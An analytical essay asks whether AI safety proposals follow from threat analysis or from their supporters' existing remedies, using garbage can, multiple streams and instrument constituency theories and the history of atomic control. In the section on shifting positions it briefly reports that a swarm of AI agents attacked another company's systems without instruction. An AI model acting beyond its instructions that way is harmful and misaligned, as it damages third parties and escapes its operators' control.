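# Do AI Safety Proposals Follow from the Problem or from Their Proponents' Standing Solutions?

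## What it means for a remedy to follow from a problem

AI governance covers the laws, institutions and company practices that steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. Much of the debate consists of proposals, such as licences for developers, limits on computing power, open release of models, basic income and international agencies. Supporters offer each one as an answer to a danger from AI, but many of the ideas are older than the danger, and often the same people or institutions had already argued for them on other grounds. We can therefore ask of any proposal whether its supporters worked out what could go wrong and arrived at the remedy, or already had the remedy and attached it to AI.

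Two proposals from June 2026 show how the question comes up. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published on 2 June, asked Congress to require a federal evaluation of the most capable models before release. The evaluating office could recommend changes but could not "approve or block deployments", and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published eight days later by OpenAI's rival Anthropic, included options for an agency to prohibit a developer's further releases and, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use.

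The two companies named nearly the same dangers. OpenAI listed cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI systems, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the building of better AI. Anthropic listed offensive cyber operations, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research. So the list of dangers did not settle whether a government may stop a release. A more detailed analysis of the danger, different values, or commitments the companies already had may have settled it instead.

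### Two hypotheses and the cases between them

A remedy here means a proposed policy or institution for reducing a danger from AI. A threat analysis describes what could go wrong, the steps that would lead to it, how likely it is and where someone could stop it. A standing solution is a remedy that a person or institution favoured, sold or specialised in before proposing it for the problem.

The problem-first hypothesis is that supporters derived the remedy from an analysis of the threat. If so, the remedy's details should match those of the threat, and a different threat would have led to a different remedy. The solution-first hypothesis is that the remedy was a standing solution, which its supporters attached to AI once AI became a worry. If so, the remedy should stay roughly the same whatever the threat turns out to be. Political scientists have had a model of this second process since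 1972, called the "garbage can", in which problems and solutions arise separately and are paired largely because of timing. Neither hypothesis implies that anyone is lying, and whether a remedy's origin counts against it is a separate question.

Many real proposals fall between the two. Sometimes people choose an existing remedy because it fits the problem. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants an AI regulator modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, the US agency that certifies aircraft. He bases this choice on the threat. He argues that AI currently resembles cars, aircraft and drugs, which are useful but can kill many people if badly designed. If AI comes to look more like weapons-grade nuclear material, he expects to need harsher measures.

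In other cases people redesign an old remedy for the new threat. Banks have long had to check who their customers are. In 2021 a Trump executive order set out to extend such "know your customer" duties to cloud computing companies, and in 2023 a Biden order, since revoked, added reporting requirements specifically for AI. The Institute for Law & AI's *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer for lawmakers, describes the resulting duty as notifying the government when foreign customers use computing resources above certain thresholds. The threshold is the redesigned part, since it makes sense only if the worry is about very large amounts of computing.

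In the third mixed case, by contrast, someone describes the problem to suit the remedy, which is harder to spot. Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security + Technology, a think tank, goes through OpenAI's proposal line by line in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary that shares the proposal's title. Khan considers the proposal's definition of safety its most consequential choice. OpenAI limits "safety" to catastrophic risks, which leaves out privacy, discrimination, fraud and job loss. Khan calls this defensible, since that is where catastrophe lies, but also convenient, since it moves the burden from the companies to government. Both can be true, but Anthropic drew its list of risks about as narrowly and still asked for a power to block. So even if the narrow definition suits OpenAI, it did not force the company to propose a weaker regulator.

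The answer can also differ between a proposal's general approach and its detailed design. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) starts from "pacing", the deliberate slowing of AI development, which an open letter by AI company employees had requested a week earlier. It notes that there are many reasons to want pacing and chooses one, minimising existential risk, as the aim for its designs. Its designs are therefore problem-first. Pacing itself was chosen before the post was written, so evidence about whether that choice was also problem-first has to come from elsewhere.

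### What a full derivation contains

A full derivation of a remedy from a problem has five parts: the harm, the causal path to it, the point where the remedy intervenes, a comparison with alternatives, and the conditions under which the remedy's supporters would drop it.

Suppose a water company lets an AI agent set the chlorine dose for a town of 40,000 people. Over-chlorinated water could reach their homes if a sensor drifts and reads too low, the agent raises the dose in response, and nobody is watching that night before the water leaves the plant three hours later. The company could intervene at the sensor, the agent, the pump or the outflow. Licensing the agent's developer would do little, because the agent responded correctly to a false reading. A night operator would probably catch the fault, but would need a salary. A mechanical stop on the pump is cheap and caps the dose whatever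 the cause. So the company fits the stop and records that it will remove it if the plant switches to ultraviolet treatment.

A consultant who has recommended licensing to water companies for ten years might visit the same plant and write that AI in the water supply is dangerous, so the town should license AI developers. The consultant names a harm and a remedy but doesn't explain how the harm would happen or how licensing would prevent it. Those steps matter because the best remedy depends on how the harm comes about. Licensing might still be right if the path were different, for instance if the agent had misread a working sensor and a test before installation would have exposed the error.

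Most of these parts have a counterpart in the Institute for Law & AI's primer. It lists six categories of harm, seven kinds of actor a law could target (from chipmakers to end users) and seven design factors for choosing among interventions. One factor is whether regulation is the right tool, since governments can also fund defensive technology, support technical standards, use their purchasing power or bring antitrust cases. The primer advises deciding on the harm before the rule.

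The causal path is the difficult part with AI. Meta's safety framework begins with catastrophic outcomes and maps the pathways that could lead to them, which is the order a problem-first account requires. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) still asked for the individual steps of each pathway, worked out with tools such as fault trees, which trace a failure back to the events that could combine to cause it. Jackson and Raman's *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, concluded that the field lacks rigorous quantitative methods for assessing the societal risks of advanced AI. Khan points out that two of the four dangers OpenAI names, loss of control and recursive self-improvement, have no accepted measurement.

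A gap in the derivation is therefore weak evidence of a standing solution, because it may only mean that nobody yet knows how to fill it. A gap that the supporters could easily have filled, such as a missing comparison between their remedy and an obvious alternative, is stronger evidence, because it is hard to blame on immature science.

Comparing alternatives takes values as well as facts. In the disagreement over blocking, Khan grants that OpenAI's design avoids putting a single government censor between a company and its release, and treats that as a legitimate aim. But the same design removes the only hard stop, and liability cannot undo a catastrophe. Someone who worries most about an overreaching state and someone who worries most about irreversible harm can agree on every step of the causal path and still choose differently. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026),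 which presents a method for comparing AI policies by fixed criteria, asks whether value-neutral policy analysis is possible. Even if it isn't, supporters can reason from a threat and a value to a remedy, provided the value is something other than a liking for that remedy.

### Five remedies

Five remedies recur in the debate:

- Licensing obliges a developer to get government permission before training or releasing a model. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, describes the Trump administration's AI framework, still unpublished in October, as a de facto licensing system.
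- Limits on computing power, or compute, restrict the chips available to developers or the size of the training runs they may carry out. The attraction is that officials can count chips and find data centres more easily than they can judge software.
- Open release means publishing a model's weights, its trained parameters, so that anyone can download and run it. Supporters offer it as protection against concentrated power. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, also calls open models part of the solution in cybersecurity.
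- Basic income pays everyone a regular sum without conditions, and related schemes give people a share in the wealth AI creates. Amodei considers income support of this kind likely to be necessary if AI permanently lowers the demand for labour on a large scale.
- International bodies would set standards, assess risks or check compliance across borders. One version is the "US-led international forum" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed in 2026, and which Lehane (2026) quotes in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*.

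### Three sources of prior commitment

When critics say that someone already wanted a remedy, they may mean that the person stands to profit from it, knows how to do it, or believes in it. People often treat these as the same, but they lead to different expectations.

The usual accusation is that a company's proposal serves its material interest. When Amodei's June essay came out, Axios, in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), expected a new round of claims that Anthropic was proposing strict rules to lock in its own dominance. Khan raises a similar suspicion about OpenAI, observing that its audits and evaluations would work as a tollbooth for a start-up trying to reach the frontier. But both companies are large frontier developers, and an interest they share cannot explain why they gave different answers on blocking. Anthropic may gain from strictness because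 it sells a reputation for caution. A critic who argues this way should be able to say in advance which proposal each company's interest would lead it to make, since almost any proposal can be made to look self-serving afterwards.

Professional expertise shapes which remedies people propose, even when they don't expect to profit. People who test models for a living notice where testing is missing, and a specialist in arms control looks for something an inspector could count. Such specialists can form what scholars call an instrument constituency, a network held together by promoting one policy tool. Their knowledge may be exactly what the problem requires, but it may also keep them from seriously considering tools they don't know how to use.

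*The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, a 2023 essay on security technologist Bruce Schneier's site, Schneier on Security, clearly reflects a political worldview. It sorts the people warning about AI into "doomsayers", "reformers" and "warriors", and tells readers to look for the money and ideology behind what each group says. It then proposes a public option for AI, by analogy with health care, and a return to "the rules that we know limit corporate power". These are standing solutions too, as the essay openly acknowledges when it says that regulators need not reinvent the wheel.

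If material interest explains someone's support for a remedy, the support should weaken when the remedy starts to cost them money. If expertise explains it, they should still support the remedy after changing employers, and should propose it for other problems too. If a worldview explains it, the same worldview should show in their other political positions, and their support may well continue despite a financial loss.

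### Three questions for any remedy

Three questions help to separate the hypotheses:

1. Did people advocate the remedy earlier for another problem?
2. Did it change when the threat assessment changed, or when its supporters' interests changed?
3. Do people support it at a cost to themselves?

A "yes" to the first question is common and doesn't prove much. It shows that a standing solution was available, as the solution-first account requires, but the same would be true if someone had searched existing solutions and chosen well. A "no" is more informative, because a remedy with no earlier history can hardly have been a standing solution.

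The second question matters more, and recent events show how awkward it is to answer. Amodei says that in 2023 and 2024 the form of the risks was too unclear for detailed rules, so Anthropic came to favour transparency. By June 2026 he thought the risks had arrived, and he asked for the power to block. His main evidence was Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, according to the company's *Policy on the AI Exponential*.

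Three months later, Amodei also endorsed slowing down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He says he changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, without being instructed to. This fits the problem-first account, which predicts that people will take up an old remedy when their assessment of the threat changes. But Amodei gave this account of his own consistency afterwards, so statements he made at the time should count for more.

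OpenAI also changed its position in September 2026, when Lehane announced support for four California bills, some of which the company had previously declined to endorse, and cited the recent jump in capabilities. But The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) placed the company's call for binding federal rules alongside preparations by both OpenAI and Anthropic to sell shares to the public. Because the threat assessment and the financial stakes were changing in the same months, either could explain the change of position. It also isn't obvious which way a share sale should push a company, since investors might welcome predictable rules or fear a regulator that can stop a product. Cases where only one of the two changed would be far more useful for distinguishing the explanations.

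The answer to the third question depends on what counts as a cost. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026) reported that Altman said in September that OpenAI's shift towards safety would carry a cost, but it is easy to announce one. Anthropic's promise to give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access is better evidence, because Amodei made it without waiting for competitors to do the same. His later steps would bind other companies too, and he says that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage. Supporting a rule that slows every competitor equally is weaker evidence than accepting a burden alone. The open letter that Lifland and colleagues discussed is similarly interesting because more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed it, asking for help to slow the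 work their employers sell.

Even a real sacrifice rules out only one of the three kinds of prior commitment. Someone who has campaigned for basic income for thirty years may gladly pay higher taxes to get it. Their willingness is good evidence that they are sincere, but no evidence that the idea came from thinking about AI.

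## Theories in which solutions come before problems

In the usual view of policymaking, officials notice a problem, analysts list possible solutions, and someone with authority picks the best one. This view goes back to the political scientist Harold Lasswell, who helped found the academic study of policy in the 1950s. *How Solutions Chase Problems* (Béland and Howlett, 2016) still calls it the orthodoxy of the field. Early critics such as Herbert Simon and Charles Lindblom doubted that officials could find the best solution, but they mostly did not question the order of the steps.

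This problem-first tradition describes how governments make policy and also sets a standard for how they should. Piross (2024), in *Instrument constituencies in the policy process*, notes that the European Commission and the UK Treasury both promote it in their official guidance. A government can fall short of the standard and still be right to aim for it. According to the theories below, the tradition is flawed as a description because people often have the solution before the problem.

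### The garbage can model

The best-known attack came out of research on universities. In *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice*, Cohen, March and Olsen (1972) described "organised anarchies", whose members have vague or inconsistent preferences and don't really understand how the organisation gets its results. They also come and go, so different people take part in different decisions. Cohen and colleagues thought every organisation is like this some of the time, and universities often are.

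In their account, four streams flow through the organisation more or less independently:

- Problems are whatever people inside or outside are worried about, from pay and careers to the state of the world.
- Solutions are somebody's product. A computer, for example, does more than solve a payroll problem that a company already had. It is "an answer actively looking for a question".
- Participants move in and out, depending on what else is demanding their time.
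- Choice opportunities are the occasions when the organisation has to decide something, such as whom to hire or how to spend a budget.

In the garbage can model, each opportunity to make a decision is like a garbage can into which people throw the problems and solutions they have at hand. The outcome depends on which decisions are open, which problems and solutions people bring to them at the time, and how long those stay under consideration.

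Cohen and colleagues turned this into a computer simulation with 10 choices, 20 problems, 10 decision makers and 20 time periods. One choice and two problems enter in each of the first ten periods. Decision makers have a limited amount of energy, and problems take energy to solve. Three behavioural assumptions drive the rest:

1. A choice requires as much energy as all the problems attached to it put together. The organisation makes the choice once the energy spent on it reaches that amount.
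2. Each decision maker works on only one choice per period, and picks the one closest to a decision among those they may take part in.
3. Each problem attaches to only one choice per period, again the one closest to a decision among those it can reach.

The decision makers together supply 5.5 units of energy per period, or 110 over the whole run. The simulation multiplies this by a "solution coefficient" of 0.6, which represents how easily the organisation can find solutions, leaving 66 usable units. Each problem requires 1.1 units under a light load, 2.2 under a moderate load and 3.3 under a heavy one, so solving all 20 takes 22, 44 or 66 units. In principle, the organisation always has enough energy to solve every problem, though it has none to spare under the heavy load.

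The organisation wastes much of this energy. Suppose two problems are attached to a choice under the moderate load, so the choice requires 4.4 units. If all ten decision makers work on it, they supply 3.3 units per period and reach a decision in the second period, after using 6.6. This is a decision by resolution, since it solves both problems, but 2.2 units were surplus. If both problems instead move to another choice after the first period, the requirement falls to zero and the organisation can decide immediately without solving either. Cohen and colleagues call this flight. They also describe decisions by oversight, which people make quickly while the problems are attached to other choices.

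They ran 324 versions, varying the load, the order of arrival, the distribution of energy, and the rules about who could decide what and which problems could reach which choices. Overall, 40 per cent of the decisions resolved a problem, with 55 per cent doing so under a light load, 30 per cent under a moderate one and 36 per cent under a heavy one. On average, the organisations made nine of their ten choices but left 12.3 of the 20 problems unsolved.

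The share of decisions that resolved a problem depended heavily on the organisation's structure. It was 58 per cent when each problem could reach only one choice, and 26 per cent when any problem could reach any choice. Important decisions were often less likely to resolve a problem than minor ones. In organisations with a hierarchy, flight and oversight accounted for 86 per cent of the important choices that came up early, and 54 per cent of the unimportant ones.

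These numbers show how an organisation could keep making decisions without solving much. They don't show that people have solutions before they have problems, because the simulation contains no particular solutions that someone could match to a particular problem. It reduces the whole stream of solutions to the coefficient of 0.6, while the problems move around. The claim that solutions come first rests on the verbal theory and the studies of universities behind it.

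In *Recycling the Garbage Can*, Bendor, Moe and Shotts (2001) raised a more damaging objection. They reran the simulation and found that its decision makers move in lockstep, whereas the theory describes disorder, so they concluded that the two are incompatible. The lockstep could arise because every decision maker follows the same rule. If all of them may work on every choice, the rule will tend to send them to the same one.

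Healy (2010), in *Crocodile Tears Lie Thick on the Page*, thought this criticism was aimed at the wrong part of the paper. People cited the paper for its imagery of problems and solutions arising separately, and paid little attention to the simulation. This is a fair defence of the imagery, but it means the imagery never had the support of a working model, so the evidence for it has to come from what researchers observe when governments make policy.

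### Kingdon's three streams

The political scientist John Kingdon extended the idea from universities to the US federal government in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. According to Mucciaroni's *The garbage can model and the study of the policy-making process*, Kingdon interviewed more than 240 people involved in federal policy, mostly on health and transport. The resulting theory, the multiple streams framework, is still in use, and Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) describes it as building directly on the garbage can model.

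Kingdon's first stream consists of problems, meaning conditions that officials have come to think they should do something about. A disaster or a sudden change in a statistic can have this effect. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), in *Multiple streams analysis*, point out that unemployment of 10 per cent attracts little notice in a country where it is always 10 per cent, but a jump from 6 to 10 per cent attracts attention. The second stream consists of policies, the proposals that specialists work on. The third is politics, including elections, pressure from interest groups and what politicians take to be the national mood.

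In the policy stream, researchers, officials, congressional staff and interest groups put forward proposals, criticise them, combine them and put them forward again, often for years. Kingdon compared this to natural selection in a "primeval soup". A proposal tends to survive if it is technically feasible, fits the specialists' values, has a tolerable cost, and looks acceptable to the public and to elected politicians. A standing solution may therefore have been through a lot of criticism by the time a politician takes it up. But only technical feasibility concerns whether the proposal would work, and the specialists may have had a different problem in mind when they assessed it.

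People also have personal reasons to keep a proposal alive. In an extract from his book in the University of Utah's *Garbage Can As a Model of Policy Making*, Kingdon mentions keeping one's job and expanding one's unit.

Major change becomes possible when officials are paying attention to a problem, a workable proposal is available, and politicians have a reason to adopt it. Kingdon called this meeting of the three streams a policy window. Policy entrepreneurs, who invest time and effort in a favoured proposal, try to join the streams before the window closes. They need to have the proposal ready, because officials' attention usually shifts before anyone can develop one. Cairney (2017) lists having a proposal ready as one of the entrepreneur's three tasks, along with framing the problem and exploiting the politicians' motive and opportunity.

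Kingdon's example of a solution that lasted longer than the problem it was first meant to solve was urban mass transit. Its advocates first presented federal support for it as a way to relieve traffic congestion. When pollution became the national concern, they argued that mass transit would clean the air by getting people out of their cars. During the energy crisis, they argued that it would save fuel.

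The advocates weren't obviously doing anything wrong, since a policy that reduced driving would help with all three problems. But their arguments all depended on subsidies reducing driving, which was doubtful. *Politics of urban transportation innovation* describes how federal assistance grew rapidly even as cars took a larger share of urban travel, and refers to studies which found that more transit spending would not change travel patterns, save energy or reduce pollution. If those studies were right, the advocates twice changed the problem that subsidies were meant to solve without fixing this flaw in their arguments.

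Mucciaroni gives an example in which the problem came first. Experts in the US Treasury proposed closing tax loopholes to make the income tax fairer. Politicians and others later supported the same reform as a way to reduce complexity and economic inefficiency, though fairness remained one of the main reasons for it. Someone who joined the debate late might have wrongly concluded that the solution came first.

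Whether the problem or the solution comes first may depend on why the window opens. Hudson quotes Nikolaos Zahariadis, who distinguishes two ways of joining the streams. When a problem opens the window, people tend to look for a solution to it. When politics opens it, for instance after an election, the winners tend to look for a problem that justifies a solution they already favour. This suggests that remedies adopted after an accident should fit their problem better than remedies adopted after a change of government.

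The framework's flexibility is also its main weakness. Mucciaroni argues that the framework as a whole can't be falsified. If an issue is on the government's agenda, then by definition some officials regard it as a problem and the politics allowed it to get there, so it is hard to imagine a case that would count against the theory. Critics similarly complain that researchers tend to identify policy windows after the policy has changed. Howlett, McConnell and Perl warn more generally in *Kingdon à la Carte* against confusing a metaphor with a model.

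In Kingdon's account, a technically infeasible proposal should normally drop out. Zhu (2008), in a study that Cairney and Zahariadis discuss, found that infeasibility could help a proposal in China, because it drew in powerful outsiders when the bureaucracy couldn't handle the matter routinely. Zhu may well be right about China, but if feasible and infeasible proposals can both succeed, feasibility no longer predicts much unless the researcher says beforehand which rule applies where.

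Jones and colleagues, whom Cairney and Zahariadis cite, counted 311 meaningful applications of the framework between 2000 and 2014, covering at least 65 countries. Others have since applied it to US strategy documents on AI. But the number of applications is poor evidence that the theory is true if it could have described almost any outcome.

Cairney and Zahariadis try to repair this with five hypotheses. One is that an issue is more likely to reach the top of the agenda if entrepreneurs can show, while a window is open, that an existing and well-received solution would solve it. This could turn out to be false, since governments might do just as well with remedies invented after the window opened.

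### Instrument constituencies

Kingdon said less about who sustains a solution when no window is open. In *Instrument Constituencies and the Supply Side of Policy Innovation* (2014), Voss and Simons studied this for emissions trading, where a government limits total pollution and issues permits that companies can buy and sell. They found that a network of people had formed around the instrument itself. Béland and Howlett write that such an instrument constituency can include academics, consultants, officials, business people and members of civil society.

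According to Voss and Simons, members of the network that keeps a policy instrument in use make two kinds of promise about it. Functional promises are about results for the public. Structural promises are about new positions for the people involved, such as jobs in a new agency, research programmes or consulting work, so the instrument also gives the members something to do. Supporters of tradable permits had promoted them before governments used them for fishing quotas or pollution, so emissions were only one application.

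Béland and Howlett looked for similar groups in social policy. Their first case was social insurance, in which workers and employers pay contributions that entitle the workers to benefits. Bismarck's government introduced it in Germany in the late nineteenth century, and reformers elsewhere studied and copied it. The American Association for Labor Legislation, founded in 1905, recommended it for both illness and unemployment. The International Labour Organization (ILO) later began promoting it around the world and still does.

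The second case was pension privatisation, which replaces a guaranteed public pension with individual savings accounts. Economists debated the idea in the 1970s, Chile's military government adopted it in the early 1980s, and the World Bank endorsed it in 1994. José Piñera, a former Chilean minister, promoted it to officials in countries as different as Kazakhstan and the United States. Supporters linked it to the rising cost of ageing populations. Adoptions declined from the mid-2000s, and the 2008 financial crisis deepened the decline, but the Cato Institute, an American think tank, kept campaigning for it.

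Members can also leave a constituency. The World Bank became more critical of private accounts from the late 1990s, after less sympathetic experts joined its leadership. Constituencies can also compete, as when the ILO defended old-age insurance while the World Bank recommended savings accounts. A group with a standing solution therefore can't be sure that governments will adopt it, since other groups have their own.

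Instrument constituencies differ from two similar kinds of group that political scientists had already named. An epistemic community is a network of experts who share knowledge and a concern about a particular problem. An advocacy coalition brings together politicians, officials and interest groups who share basic political beliefs. Members of an instrument constituency support the same policy tool, but may not share expertise, a concern about a problem or political beliefs. If emissions trading turned out not to reduce emissions, an epistemic community of climate scientists should look for another policy that does, and an advocacy coalition that believes in free markets might move to another market-based policy. An instrument constituency would be more likely to redesign the trading scheme or find something else to trade.

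The influence of these groups is harder to establish. Béland and Howlett say that their case studies "do not feature strict causal arguments", because they only wanted to show that instrument constituencies exist outside environmental policy. But they also say there is strong evidence that the campaign for private pensions directly affected their spread, and point out that adoptions rose in the mid-1990s, while the World Bank and others were promoting private pensions. The timing suggests that the campaign had an effect, but governments with strained pension budgets might have wanted private accounts anyway. The cases are much better evidence that people promoted the same instrument for decades than that their promotion caused governments to adopt it.

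Piross reviewed 17 articles with case studies of instrument constituencies and asked which observations would distinguish these constituencies from other groups. Conferences and associations are weak evidence, because epistemic communities and advocacy coalitions organise them too. Stronger evidence is that supporters attach the same instrument to new problems over the years, or promote it in several policy areas. Mexico's payments for ecosystem services, for example, began as an environmental programme and later became a poverty-reduction programme. In the UK, the instruments of "social investment" hardly changed while their supporters changed the problems they were meant to solve.

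Most of the 17 articles support the theory, but they don't show how common instrument constituencies are, because Piross included only articles that described evidence on the theory's specific propositions. For example, a study of administrative reform in Italy found no instrument constituency, so it contained little about the propositions, and Piross left it out of the detailed review. Piross also points out a limit on any test of these theories. Showing that a policy was not a rational response to a problem doesn't show that an instrument constituency was behind it, because policymaking can go wrong in many other ways.

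### What the theories predict about AI remedies

Suppose attackers use an AI model to shut down part of a country's power grid, and the government responds by requiring developers to have their models tested before release. Each theory gives a different account of how that requirement came about.

On the problem-first account, officials would first find out how the attack worked, then compare testing with alternatives such as securing the grid's software, and choose testing if it could have prevented the attack. If they found that the attackers used an old model that anyone could already download, support for testing new models as a response to this attack should fall.

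In the garbage can model, the result depends more on timing. A testing requirement might become law because a technology bill was already moving through the legislature and someone had a clause ready to add. The model also predicts that governments will make many decisions about AI while leaving many of the dangers unresolved, especially when legislators are overloaded. Its conditions seem to hold fairly well in AI policy, since people disagree about its goals, experts don't know how to measure several of the risks, and the participants change quickly.

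According to the multiple streams framework, the government would choose testing because specialists had spent years making it workable and acceptable. If an engineer thought of a better remedy the week after the attack, it would probably come too late. We should therefore expect laws passed after an AI incident to consist largely of earlier proposals, trimmed to make them less expensive and reduce opposition. If governments repeatedly adopted remedies that no one had proposed before the incident, that would count against this prediction.

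If there is an instrument constituency for testing, its members should have recommended testing for other AI problems before the attack, and they should keep recommending it after the public has forgotten the attack. They would also be developing standards, training testers and setting up organisations to employ them. They could do this out of professional conviction, without regulatory capture, in which the regulated industry steers the rules towards its own interests. The old downloadable model would be a good test of their position, because members of a constituency would probably respond by looking for another reason to require testing, such as the next attack.

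These predictions become harder to check when advocates know the theories or have worked out the same lessons themselves. Whittlestone, who advises on AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, gives advice in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* that closely resembles Kingdon's account of what entrepreneurs do. The piece followed the Paris AI summit of early 2025, where US Vice President JD Vance said he had not come to talk about AI safety.

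Whittlestone recommends making better arguments for safety and preparing blueprints for regulation that has no chance today but might after an incident. Whittlestone also suggests looking for policies that reduce AI risks and "genuinely serve other political or policy goals". Using AI to develop vaccines could protect against pathogens engineered with AI while appealing to a government that wants innovation. Better monitoring of AI capabilities could help with national security, and preparing for AI-assisted attacks on infrastructure makes sense even for a government that doubts the more extreme risks. Whittlestone rules out "shoehorning" safety policies in under false pretences.

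Unlike the mass transit advocates, who kept their solution and changed the problem, Whittlestone's advocates choose among solutions to a fixed problem. But they would choose partly by what politicians already want, so they could pass over the most effective remedy for a more popular one. The public record could also look much the same in both cases, with supporters offering one policy as an answer to safety, security and economic growth in turn. Piross treats that pattern as some of the best evidence for an instrument constituency. To find out whether the supporters had started from the danger, a researcher would need to see what they wrote before they began looking for political allies.

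## International bodies, from aircraft and the atom to AI

Supporters of international control have been writing about dangerous technologies since the 1920s, so historians can see what they wanted before each new danger appeared. Zaidi's *Technological Internationalism and World Order* follows their plans from aircraft to the atomic bomb. People worried about AI have since proposed similar international bodies, often modeled on those for atomic energy.

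### From aircraft to the atom

Between the world wars, many Europeans feared that bombers would destroy their cities. Supporters of the League of Nations, the forerunner of the United Nations, responded with plans to put aviation under international control. *Technological Internationalism* (Zaidi, 2021) describes proposals from around the time of the 1932 disarmament conference in Geneva. Under these proposals, countries would give up their bombers and large airliners and keep only light aircraft, while the League would run its own air force and airline.

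Including the airliners made sense as a safety measure, since a country could convert them into bombers. But supporters also hoped that international civil aviation would bind nations together through trade and communication, and that the League's air force would enforce international law. In his book chapter *The Shape of Things to Come* (2021), Zaidi argues that the British plans reflected national enthusiasm for aviation and Britain's strength in the air, as well as the fear of bombing.

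The plans came back during the Second World War as a way to arm the new United Nations. A version went into Article 45 of the UN Charter, although the UN never formed an air force. After August 1945, internationalists turned to atomic energy. They proposed an atomic commission staffed by experts, much as they had earlier proposed an international air bureau to regulate aircraft. They also kept the idea of an international air police, now armed with atomic bombs.

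People had clearly proposed this remedy before the atomic bomb existed. But aircraft and atomic energy posed similar problems, so the remedy's age doesn't show that anyone misapplied it. Both technologies had civilian uses that a country could turn to war, and both endangered whole cities. Someone reasoning only from the danger might therefore have proposed similar plans for both.

Zaidi's better evidence comes from comparing the atomic plans with one another. Atomic scientists, world federalists, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and the United Nations Association competed to have their own schemes adopted in the United States. In *A Battle for Atomic Internationalism* (2021), another chapter of the book, he concludes that the proponents' visions of international relations, ideas about expertise and responses to each other shaped these schemes as much as the threat did.

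David Lilienthal, who chaired the group behind the best-known American plan, said in a 1963 lecture at Princeton, "We became obsessed with the idea of a Single Solution for the Atom." He attributed this obsession to the bomb rather than to an earlier commitment. The weapon was so powerful that he and his colleagues thought only an equally sweeping remedy could meet it. On this account, the threat came before the solution, and their mistake was to infer the size of the remedy from the size of the threat. However, Lilienthal was looking back after 17 years and a failed negotiation, and Zaidi thinks he remembered the proposals as more uniform than they were.

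### Reasoning from uranium

The best evidence for the problem-first account is what Lilienthal's group wrote at the time. In January 1946 a State Department committee under Dean Acheson appointed five consultants, with Lilienthal as chairman. The others were the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and executives from New Jersey Bell, Monsanto and General Electric. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), the consultants insisted that they "did not begin with a preconceived plan".

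The consultants did begin with a preconceived goal. The US government had already committed itself to seeking international control, and their job was to work out what form it should take. They started with the obvious answer, inspection. Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, had proposed a UN inspection system the previous November.

The consultants gave up the idea of relying on inspection after studying how people make atomic bombs. Nuclear power and bombs require many of the same production steps, so an inspector would have to work out what a plant's owners intended. A single plant for separating uranium by diffusion would need about 300 inspectors. They would have to know as much as the people running the plant, but few good scientists would want the job, which offered "a motive pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task". The consultants worried most about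 rivalry. As long as competing nations ran their own plants, each would suspect the others of cheating and so have a reason to cheat first.

The consultants found an alternative in the physics. Uranium is the only natural substance that can sustain a chain reaction, and thorium, the other candidate, is no use without it. They wrote that protection would be vastly more difficult if a country could get atomic energy from clay or iron. Because uranium was indispensable, an international agency that controlled it could control every later step in producing atomic energy.

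The agency did not need to own the whole industry. The consultants called an activity dangerous if it helped to solve one of three problems in making a bomb: obtaining the raw material, turning it into enough plutonium or uranium-235, or building the weapon. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, as most people call the document, sorts the field accordingly:

- The agency alone would mine and refine uranium, enrich it, make plutonium and do research on atomic explosives.
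- Countries and companies could use radioactive tracers in medicine and science, and run small research reactors.
- They could also run power reactors under some supervision, if the fuel was "denatured", meaning treated so that nobody could readily use it in a bomb.

Ownership also removed the need to judge intentions. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* gives the example of a uranium mine. If countries may mine uranium for peaceful purposes, inspectors have to find out where the ore goes. But if only the agency may mine it, anyone else who opens a mine breaks the agreement, and other countries can react without waiting for proof of a bomb.

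This is close to a full derivation. The consultants described the path to the harm, found the places to block it, and compared their plan with the most popular alternative. They had expected to list the options without recommending any. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) points out that one of their premises was false, because denaturing doesn't work. But the consultants had stated the premise openly, so a reader who learned of the error could tell which of the "safe" reactors were not safe. They had also said that the agency would need to keep re-examining the line between safe and dangerous work.

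Still, the wider hopes that Zaidi describes appear here too. The consultants wanted readers to judge the plan partly by whether it set a useful precedent for cooperation in other fields, which has little to do with uranium. Lilienthal had also come from the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public agency that built dams and sold electricity. His experience there may well have suggested the design of the proposed Atomic Development Authority, which would own plants and develop the technology, but it doesn't explain why executives from Monsanto and General Electric agreed to keep private companies out of much of a new industry.

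### The federalists and the financier

World federalists wanted countries to hand some of their powers to a representative world government, as the American states had handed some of theirs to a federal government in 1787. Their movement began well before the atomic bomb. According to Young World Federalists, a campaign group, Rosika Schwimmer and Lola Maverick Lloyd founded the first purely world federalist organisation in 1937. Baratta, in *The Politics of World Federation*, describes wider calls for a world government by 1939, as the League of Nations collapsed. *One World*, a 1943 book by the politician Wendell Willkie, sold 1.5 million copies in four months, according to an essay published by Common Dreams, a progressive news site. Emery Reves made the full argument in *The Anatomy of Peace*, a few months before the first atomic test.

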